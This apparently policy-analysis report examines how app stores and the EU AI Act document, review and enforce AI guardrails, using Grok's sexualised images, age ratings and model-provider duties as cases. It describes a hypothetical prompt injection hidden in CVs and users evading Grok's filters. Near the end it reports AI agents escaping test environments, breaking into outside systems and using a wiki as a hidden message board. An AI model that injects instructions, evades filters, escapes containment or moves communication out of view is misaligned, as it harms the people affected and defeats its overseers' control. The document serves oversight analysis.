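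In October the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, used test accounts registered to 13-year-olds and found 135 apps across the two stores that could make nonconsensual sexual images, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Apple replied that it had removed 28 of the apps before receiving the group's findings and had acted against the others that broke its rules. It also objected that the researchers had used older software without its current parental controls.

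That objection concerns whether a child could have installed the apps, not whether they should have passed review. But the count of 135 isn't enough to calculate a miss rate. A researcher would also need to know how many such apps the stores rejected, and only Apple and Google have that figure. In an earlier letter, from April, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had asked Apple for something close to that figure, namely how many apps with these functions the company had found through its own processes and how many it had acted against.

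Three other senators wrote to both stores in November and set a deadline of 9 December for answers. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes updating apps after review as a common tactic, and the senators questioned the companies' ability to "monitor apps after approval". TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that in July the city formally demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google five.

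When Apple finds prohibited content in an app that is already on sale, it can ask the developer to remove the content and "provide a plan" for better compliance, under wording it added to rule 1.2 in June 2026. Depending on the response, Apple may take the app down until the developer can demonstrate improvements. For egregious or repeated violations, it can remove the app immediately and expel the developer. The process closely resembles how Apple handled its dispute with the makers of Grok five months earlier.

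### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own app and is built into the social network X. In early January 2026, people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children, many of them made from photographs, and sharing the images on X.

On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their own terms against both apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators letter to Apple and Google* (2026). They asked the companies to remove the apps, at least while the companies investigated, and to explain in writing by 23 January how they had assessed them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*. In Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators also argue that inaction would undermine the companies'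 claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. On 14 January a coalition of 28 organisations made a similar request to Google in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations Call* (2026). Neither company answered Smalley's request for comment, according to *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X*.

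Apple had been dealing with the developers in private. It told the senators this in a letter dated 30 January, which became public when NBC News obtained it in April. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter. Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage. It found that both apps violated its guidelines and required the developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation.

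The developers submitted an update to Grok, but Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough". They then submitted new versions of both X and Grok. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app from the store. After further discussion and more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved the latest version, which by this account followed at least two rejections.

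Apple asked for a plan, but in the quoted passages it judged versions of the apps. A reviewer could hardly tell from a plan alone that an app had improved, so Apple probably looked at what the apps did. It is unclear from the passages how it did so, how many harmful requests it tried, or why X passed when Grok didn't, although both gave people access to the same chatbot. The most likely reason is that the two apps had different safeguards around the chatbot.

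The missing details could have affected the verdict. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026), the changes xAI announced in January included limiting image editing to paying subscribers, restricting how users could edit pictures of real people, and blocking image generation in certain countries. The first and third changes limit who can use these features, so a reviewer with a free account or in a blocked country would have seen a large improvement that a paying user elsewhere might not have seen.

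Apple's standard is also unclear. "Substantially improved" compares Grok with its own behaviour in early January, when it was producing these images in large numbers, so an app could meet that standard and still produce many of them. Apple might have applied a stricter test, but the public can't tell without seeing the plan, the test results or the threshold for approval.

When NBC News examined Grok again in the spring, it found dozens of sexualised images of people who had not consented, all from about the previous month. The volume had fallen considerably since January, but some users had got around the restrictions with new wordings that put women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. The findings show that the safeguards could still fail after Apple's approval, but not how often, because NBC News could not count the requests that Grok refused. They also don't prove that Apple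 made a mistake in January, because users' tactics and the safeguards may both have changed after that.

After the NBC News report, X published its own description of the safeguards, which MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reproduces. X said it prohibits "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and the use of its tools to undress real people. It listed continuous monitoring of public usage, real-time analysis of evasion attempts, frequent model updates, prompt filters and "additional safeguards".

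A reader of this statement can't predict whether Grok would make a picture of a colleague in a towel. The ban may not cover such a picture, because it may not count as "explicit", in which case NBC News and X were describing different harms. The phrase "public usage" leaves unclear whether xAI monitors what people make in private. X also gave no miss rate and no date, so Apple's reviewers could not have used this text to decide whether the app had improved enough.

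Google's policy explicitly prohibits sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the senators had also written to the company. But the reports on Apple's letter don't mention any similar demand or rejection by Google. According to Sherman, both stores still offered Grok in December 2026.

### Age ratings that developers report themselves

Both stores also depend on developers to describe how suitable their apps are for children. Apple requires developers to answer its age-rating questions honestly, so that the rating works properly with parental controls. Google uses a system run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), in which developers complete a questionnaire and an algorithm converts their answers into ratings. The coalition says it issues the ratings immediately, in an explanation quoted in a letter to Google from the Office of Senator Ossoff.

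A puzzle game's developer can answer such questions because it knows what the game contains. What the photo-editing chatbot shows depends on what users ask for and whether the filters block it, so if the firm declares that its app contains no sexual images, it is predicting that its guardrails will work.

Age ratings are also one of the few self-reported safety claims in the stores that outsiders have checked against the apps. On 30 July 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple and Google about how reliable the ratings are. The letter to Apple cites a Wall Street Journal article about researchers who, in 24 hours at the end of 2024, found about 200 apps with inappropriate content that were rated for children. Some gave access to anonymous chat, and others to violent or sexualised games. The letter to Google cites the Digital Childhood Institute, an advocacy group, which found that 90% of the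 apps in Google's store had the lowest rating, suitable from age three, and that none had an adults-only rating.

Neither figure is an error rate. The researchers who found the 200 apps were looking for bad examples, and the letter doesn't state how many apps they examined. The 90% probably includes many calculator and torch apps that are suitable for a three-year-old. The absence of any adults-only app is more suspicious, but it could also mean that Google keeps such apps out of the store. The 200 apps do show that false or mistaken answers can get past a store that reviews every app, even when an outsider can find the error within a day. A weak filter is harder to spot than an open chat room, so stores are likely to miss inaccurate claims about guardrails at least as easily.

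When Apple responded to the findings about 13-year-olds' accounts in November, it pointed to the more detailed age ratings introduced in early 2026. Having more categories helps honest developers answer more precisely but doesn't correct false answers. At least one of the apps the Tech Transparency Project found was rated for ages nine and over.

Ossoff asked both companies what part self-reporting and review play in their ratings, what prompts them to reconsider a rating, and how many staff work on the problem. He also asked how many complaints about wrong ratings they had received in the past year and how they measure whether the ratings work. The answers were due by 21 August.

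One of Senator Ossoff's questions was what the stores do when an app's terms of service set a higher minimum age than its store rating. A chatbot's terms might restrict it to adults, for example, while the store presents it as suitable for younger teenagers. The developer supplied both the terms and the answers behind the rating, so a store could find such contradictions by comparing the documents, without testing any apps.

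## EU technical documentation for high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act requires much more writing than either app store, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system has to compile technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, only the provider's own staff have to read this documentation before the system goes on sale.

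### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. According to the law firm Cooley, these are in areas that include employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a toy or medical device, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU law.

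Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its intended use than on its technology. A chatbot that helps pupils with their homework is probably not high-risk, but a system that evaluates what they have learned is. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that not every system in the listed sectors is high-risk. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must then write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. A provider could therefore avoid the full technical documentation by writing one much shorter document, and a mistake in that document might go unnoticed unless an authority asked to see it.

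Providers do not need the file yet. The duty was due to begin for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone it. The duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt unless the provider significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to write the file. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing a filter would count as a significant change.

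The EU delayed the rules mainly because the harmonised standards were late. European standards organisations write these detailed specifications at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the Act. Key standards were still unavailable when the EU agreed the delay, according to Cooley, and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. It also requires the Commission to request joint standards, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains would let a manufacturer follow one set for both the AI Act and the older product laws. The standards matter for guardrails because the Act has no pass marks of its own, and a standard could specify how to test a filter or how many misses are acceptable.

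### What the file must contain

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must include at least the nine points in the Commission's *Annex IV*. None of these points names guardrails or filters, but several cover both.

For example, a hypothetical firm sells employers a tool that uses a language model to rank job applications. Some candidates hide instructions in their CVs, such as white text telling the model to rank them first, so the firm added a filter to detect such text. The tool also can't reject anyone until a recruiter confirms the decision.

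Point 1 requires the firm to state the tool's purpose, its version and every form in which the firm sells it, such as a download or an API. A reader learns from this which product the file describes, but not whether the filter works in every form.

Point 2 covers how the firm built and tested the tool. The firm has to explain how the software components feed into one another, how it used or modified other companies' models, and what trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. A reader should therefore be able to tell whether the filter runs before the ranking and why the firm accepted a certain number of false alarms. The firm must also assess which human oversight measures the tool needs.

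The testing rules are the most demanding part of the list. The provider must describe its test data, its procedures and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and must include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Records of this kind exposed the errors in the description of CASCADE. The cybersecurity entry reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place", and a provider could answer it in a sentence.

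Point 3 covers the system's limits. The firm must state the expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups of people, and name the foreseeable unintended outcomes and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. These outcomes could include the filter flagging honest CVs, or recruiters confirming every rejection without reading the application. The firm decides which outcomes were foreseeable, so a reader needs to know something about recruitment as well as software to judge whether any are missing.

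Point 4 requires the firm to justify its choice of metrics, which lets an assessor challenge a figure like the fictional messaging filter's "99% accurate". Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, which is the firm's process for identifying and dealing with risks. Point 6 covers relevant changes over the system's life, such as a new filter. Point 7 requires a list of the harmonised standards the firm applied or, if it applied none, a detailed description of what it did instead. Point 8 requires a copy of the declaration that the system conforms to EU law.

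Point 9 describes how the firm will evaluate the tool's performance after sale, and includes its monitoring plan. The Act originally empowered the Commission to impose a template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change is meant to give providers more flexibility, but it will probably also make the plans harder to compare.

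A provider could cover every point on this long list without giving a miss rate for any guardrail. For example, the recruitment firm might report how accurately the tool ranks candidates and mention the filter only in its software diagram.

Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and outside assessors have to accept. The Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The form must cover the elements of Annex IV, but how much a smaller firm writes about its guardrails will depend on the questions the Commission includes.

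### A weak entry and a strong one

The recruitment firm could write this about its guardrails:

> The system includes robust safeguards against manipulated applications. Testing confirmed a high level of accuracy. Recruiters oversee all decisions, and our cybersecurity measures follow industry best practice.

Or it could write this:

> Version 4.1 of the filter checks CVs in English, French and German for text addressed to the ranking model. It does not check images or linked websites. If it finds such text, the tool withholds the score and shows the passage to a recruiter, who must read the CV within two working days. On 29 November 2027 we tested this version on 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions and 5,000 ordinary ones. It missed 60 of the CVs with hidden instructions (6%) and flagged 100 of the ordinary ones (2%). It flagged 5% of the 1,000 ordinary CVs that were machine translations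 and 1.25% of the rest, and we do not yet know why. The tool cannot reject a candidate until a recruiter confirms. In our pilot, recruiters confirmed 97% of the suggested rejections, half of them in under ten seconds, so we do not count on this step to catch errors. Appendix C contains the signed test log.

A hurried assessor with a checklist might accept the weak entry because it mentions oversight, testing and cybersecurity, but no behaviour of the tool could prove it wrong.

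An employer could use the strong entry to plan. If 10,000 people apply and 100 of them hide instructions, the filter should catch 94 and miss six. It should also flag about 198 honest applicants, so recruiters would have to read 292 CVs by hand. The figures on translated CVs indicate that the guardrail may put people who apply in a foreign language at a disadvantage, which the 2% average hides. The pilot also shows that "recruiters oversee all decisions" can be true even when recruiters barely review them.

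### What the provider must tell deployers

The employer in this example is a deployer, so it receives instructions for use, not the file. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They overlap with the file but contain more conclusions and less evidence.

| Subject | File for authorities | Instructions for deployers |
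|---|---|---|
| Testing | Procedures, data, metrics, and dated and signed logs | The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, with metrics for accuracy |
| Weak spots | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Circumstances that may lower performance or create risks, including foreseeable misuse |
| Human oversight | The measures, with an assessment of which ones the system needs | The measures |
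| Changes | Planned changes and a record of relevant past ones | Planned changes and necessary maintenance, including software updates |
| After sale | The provider's monitoring system and plan | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs |

The employer might therefore read that the filter misses 6% of hidden instructions, but would have no log to check this figure against. The employer would learn about the translated CVs only if the firm treated them as a known circumstance that affects accuracy, or judged it "appropriate" to report performance for that group. Neither document is intended for job applicants.

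The provider must include a copy of the instructions in the file, so an authority can compare what the provider promised employers with the provider's own test results. If the instructions gave a miss rate of 1% and the signed test log showed 6%, the authority would have found a false statement without running the tool.

### Who checks the file

The recruitment firm writes the file, but it may not know everything that belongs in it, especially if it rents its language model. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools don't have to sign one, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

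The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers carry out this check themselves for all the uses in Annex III except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, in which the provider examines the information in its own file. A firm that wrote the weak entry would therefore also judge whether it was adequate.

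For biometric systems, the provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has adopted them, equivalent common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, must assess the file. Safety components follow the procedure for the product they belong to. The Omnibus clarifies that including high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself require an outside assessment if the product law allows self-assessment and the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

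Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body can test a system as well as read its documentation. It can demand further evidence or tests and, where relevant, have full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. It also audits the provider periodically and may test the system again then. With these powers, an assessor could send the recruitment tool 200 doctored CVs and count how many got through. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

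A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, this doesn't apply to changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation. The exception gives providers a reason to describe planned changes in detail, but a provider that plans for a wide range of changes could let a filter change considerably without a new assessment.

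Article 21 of the Act, which the Omnibus didn't change, lets national authorities obtain the documentation after sale by making a reasoned request. The Commission's AI Office takes their place for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need, and the authority must get them from the provider if necessary. For example, an equality body investigating complaints from rejected applicants could obtain the test results on translated CVs this way.

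*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the Act's penalty rules, sets out the maximum fines. A provider that breaches its duties, including those on documentation, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit for giving an authority or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million for a system that breaks the rules, but only €10 million for misleading the authority about it. These limits give a company with a bad filter little extra reason to be frank, although it might owe both fines if the authority found out. Authorities must also consider how far a company cooperated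 when they set the amount.

### Whether expert readers agree

Companies publish hardly any documentation of this kind, so researchers studying how people judge it have had to invent some. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write 120 excerpts from the files of fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, including recruitment, and five sets of requirements: risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. The researchers aimed for compliance in a third of the excerpts and for a breach in the rest. Six people with legal training, ranging from a law student to qualified lawyers, rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three people rating each excerpt.

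Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one strict and one lenient judge, without whom the figure would have been about 0.79. But either kind of judge might assess a real provider's file. In the worst case, the three readers scored the risk management of a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. On average, they disagreed most about data and about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which would include many claims about filters.

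One excerpt, about a traffic-safety system, resembles the strong entry for the recruitment tool. The fictional provider admits that outlying and poorer neighbourhoods have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, that the system's risk scores were 17% lower for incidents there, and that it has only partly corrected this. The experts gave the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 for compliance, mostly because the problem remained. Those scores are fair, but they show why a provider might prefer to be vague, since assessors can find fault using the same figures that help readers predict failures. Assessors can weaken this incentive by marking down missing figures too, as one of the three did in objecting that the provider hadn't reported what its corrections achieved.

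Marino and colleagues also gave the excerpts to ten language models, all now more than a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, scoring within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and fewer than 2% lower, so inspections that relied on it would have been lenient. Current models may well do better, and they could let an authority screen every file it receives at low cost. Marino and colleagues warn that providers could then write their files to get high scores from the model.

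The larger limitation is that the systems described don't exist, so a judge's score for a description of a filter can't be checked against how the filter behaves. The experiment therefore measures whether readers agree about a text, not whether the text predicts behaviour. The judges also saw short excerpts about one requirement at a time and couldn't question the provider's engineers, as real assessors often do.

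### The ban on intimate images without consent

The photo-editing chatbot that a small firm offered to the app stores is not high-risk, so its provider does not need to prepare technical documentation under Annex IV. But since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Cooley, systems already on the market are not exempt. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

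Whether the ban covers a product can depend on its guardrails. The European Union prohibits providers from selling any system whose intended purpose is to make such material. A general image tool is banned only if it can produce the material foreseeably and repeatedly without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse that comes to light. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions only the safeguards in its summary, which could give the false impression that an app built to undress people without their consent might stay on sale if it had some. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the material.

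The preamble to the Omnibus lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible measures, along with trained refusals, content filters, abuse detection and ways for people to report images. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A list of safeguards like the one X published for Grok would therefore not be enough. The provider of the photo-editing chatbot would need something closer to a dated test of the current version in each of its apps, using known evasive wordings and counting the images that got through, and a record of the reports it received and how it responded. The ban doesn't require the provider to keep this information in any particular document, so a firm that never wrote it down may have little evidence to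 show an authority.

The Omnibus doesn't set a maximum number of failures either. The binding text's "reliably prevent" sounds stricter than the preamble's "sufficiently reduce", and courts may have to decide how much stricter it is. The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so most of the pictures of women in towels and sports bras that NBC News found in the spring would probably fall outside it.

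Testing whether an AI system will generate child sexual abuse material creates a legal problem, because a tester who gets the system to do so has produced illegal images. Under the preamble, the ban should not prevent such testing, but only where national law provides a defence for it.

The hardest cases may be image models that anyone can download, because users can often remove a separate filter. The Omnibus doesn't define "significant technical modification". If deleting a few lines of code doesn't count as one, the provider can't rely on a removable filter and will have to show that the model itself refuses to make such images or never learned how.

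## EU documentation for general-purpose AI models

The firm with the photo-editing chatbot rents its model from a larger company, and the AI Act requires that company to write documentation too. The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, whereas the Omnibus postponed those for high-risk systems. The European Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. It does this through its AI Office, which supervises model providers for the whole EU.

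### Two documents about every model

Article 53 of the Act requires a provider to write two descriptions of its model. The provider must keep one ready in case the AI Office or a national authority requests it, and give the other to firms that want to build the model into their products. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the description for authorities. The provider must state which tasks the model is meant for, what its usage policy allows, how it distributes the model, and the model's architecture, size and licence. It must also explain its main design choices in training, where the data came from, how it looked for unsuitable or biased material, and how much computing power and energy it used. Article 53 adds the testing process and the results. None of this covers the filters around a model, and it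 covers trained refusals only indirectly, as a design choice or a test result.

Annex XII, which covers the description for other firms, is shorter. It includes practical matters, such as the largest input the model accepts, but leaves out test results. The photo-editing firm could therefore learn the maximum image size but not how often the model produces an undressed image of a person when asked. The firm could argue that it should get that figure, because Article 53 also requires the document to give such firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. One of those duties is now to keep the product from making intimate images without consent.

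If the supplier still refused, the firm could complain to the AI Office. The European Commission has set up a channel for firms that build on other companies' models, but complainants have to identify themselves. A small firm may hesitate to do that when its product depends on the supplier.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to write either document if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A small firm may therefore download an image model whose provider didn't have to describe what the model refuses. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

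### What systemic risk adds

A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

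Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. Annex XI requires such a provider to describe its evaluations in detail, including the criteria, metrics, results and method for finding limitations. Where applicable, it must describe its adversarial testing and how it adapted the model, for example by fine-tuning. It must also explain, where applicable, how the software components feed into one another, as in the file for a high-risk system. A thorough provider would therefore mention its filters in that explanation.

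Only the authorities are entitled to these additions. Annex XII stays the same, so firms have a right to the same short list of facts whether they build on one of the world's most capable models or a less capable one.

### The Code of Practice

A provider could satisfy Article 55's general wording in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most relevant providers have signed. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

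That chapter covers models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a company-wide safety and security framework, then a separate report on each model.

The company makes the commitments in its framework before it knows how a particular model will turn out. It divides each systemic risk into tiers, explains which level of risk it would accept and why, and outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier, states which events during development will trigger extra tests, and names who is responsible. A reader can learn from the framework what the company says it will do if, for example, a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, but not whether the safeguards exist yet.

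Of all the documents in EU regulation, the model report comes closest to what a reader needs to predict behaviour. In it, the provider lists the versions of the model that it offers or uses and the differences between their safeguards. Anthropic would therefore have to explain how Fable differs from Mythos, which has the same weights. The provider also describes how it intends the model to behave, lists the topics on which the model should refuse, and supplies the system prompt.

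The provider then describes every safety mitigation it has implemented. The code uses "safety mitigation" for measures such as filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and restricting access to vetted users. The provider must also explain how these measures meet the code's requirements and what their limitations are. One limitation listed in the code is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect.

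The code requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to remove refusals by fine-tuning. An appendix asks signatories to assess how far their mitigations work as planned, how far someone could circumvent or disable them, and how likely this is to change. The code does not set a minimum level of robustness. If hired attackers needed 40 hours to get past a biology filter, the provider would have to decide whether that was sufficient, and the AI Office could later disagree.

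In the report, the provider must give the results of all tests that bear on systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored them, and compare the risk with and without the mitigations. It must also attach any available reports by outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An assessor could use these samples to find scoring errors, such as a partial answer to a question about nerve agents that was counted as a refusal.

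The provider must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. A provider might write, for example, that its justification depends on nobody outside the company finding a jailbreak that works on most biology questions. If somebody then published such a jailbreak, the AI Office could cite that statement as grounds for saying the justification no longer holds.

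The report has large gaps in its coverage of ordinary use. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but sexualised pictures of a particular person, or a homework helper's poor answers to a distressed child, may never count as systemic. The code also does not require a false-positive rate, so the report on a model that refused to explain what protein is could satisfy the code without mentioning the refusal.

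### When the documents are due

The code has deadlines for the framework, the model report and reports of serious incidents:

| Document | First version | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release | Reassessed at least every 12 months |
| Model report | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if the justification weakens materially |
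| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The company sends the AI Office a new or updated framework, or an updated model report, within five business days of confirming it. The copies are unredacted, unless national security law requires redaction, and come with a log of changes.

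Under these rules, a provider that loosens a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, has to update its report before releasing the change, but only if the change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. If the provider decides it doesn't, it can wait until the next six-monthly update, so the AI Office could be reading about a stricter filter than the one in use.

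The public receives even less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the results and mitigations, but the company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This lets companies keep trigger phrases from attackers, but it could also let them withhold an embarrassing miss rate.

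### From conversation to fines

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, where its staff discuss a provider's practices and ask for clarification. Before August 2026 it could do little else. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information.

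The office can now formally request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline. It can cover the documents described above and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

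Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The practical rules came into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects experts.

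If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, where the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A promise about a filter could therefore become an obligation.

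The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. Article 101 applies this limit to breaches of the rules, refusals of access and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a model provider faces the same maximum fine for concealing a weak safeguard as for having one. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the fine for misleading the AI Office could reach €30 million, three times the limit for misleading an authority about a high-risk system.

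### The first requests

Reports date the first formal requests variously from 24 August to 1 September 2026, but the Commission's own statements place them in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv, in an article dated 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and who is therefore well placed to know, gives the exact date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 1 September date comes from The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which carries a report of what the Commission said that day about requests it had already sent.

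The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, but probably far fewer had to explain their safeguards. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked the 30 or so companies about copyright, and certain developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

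On safety, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The monitoring question is directly relevant to runtime guardrails. A company could answer it by listing its classifiers, or by giving the share of traffic each one covers and the number of cases it misses. The Commission has not said publicly which kind of answer it would accept.

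### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder because of incidents in the summer. During testing, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

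They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises. This is one of the few known cases in which an official reader has found developers' own accounts of their safety practices inadequate. The judgement would be more useful to other providers if the office had explained what was missing.

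OpenAI filed a separate incident report after its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires prompt reporting, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. According to Cornelißen, Regnier said that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

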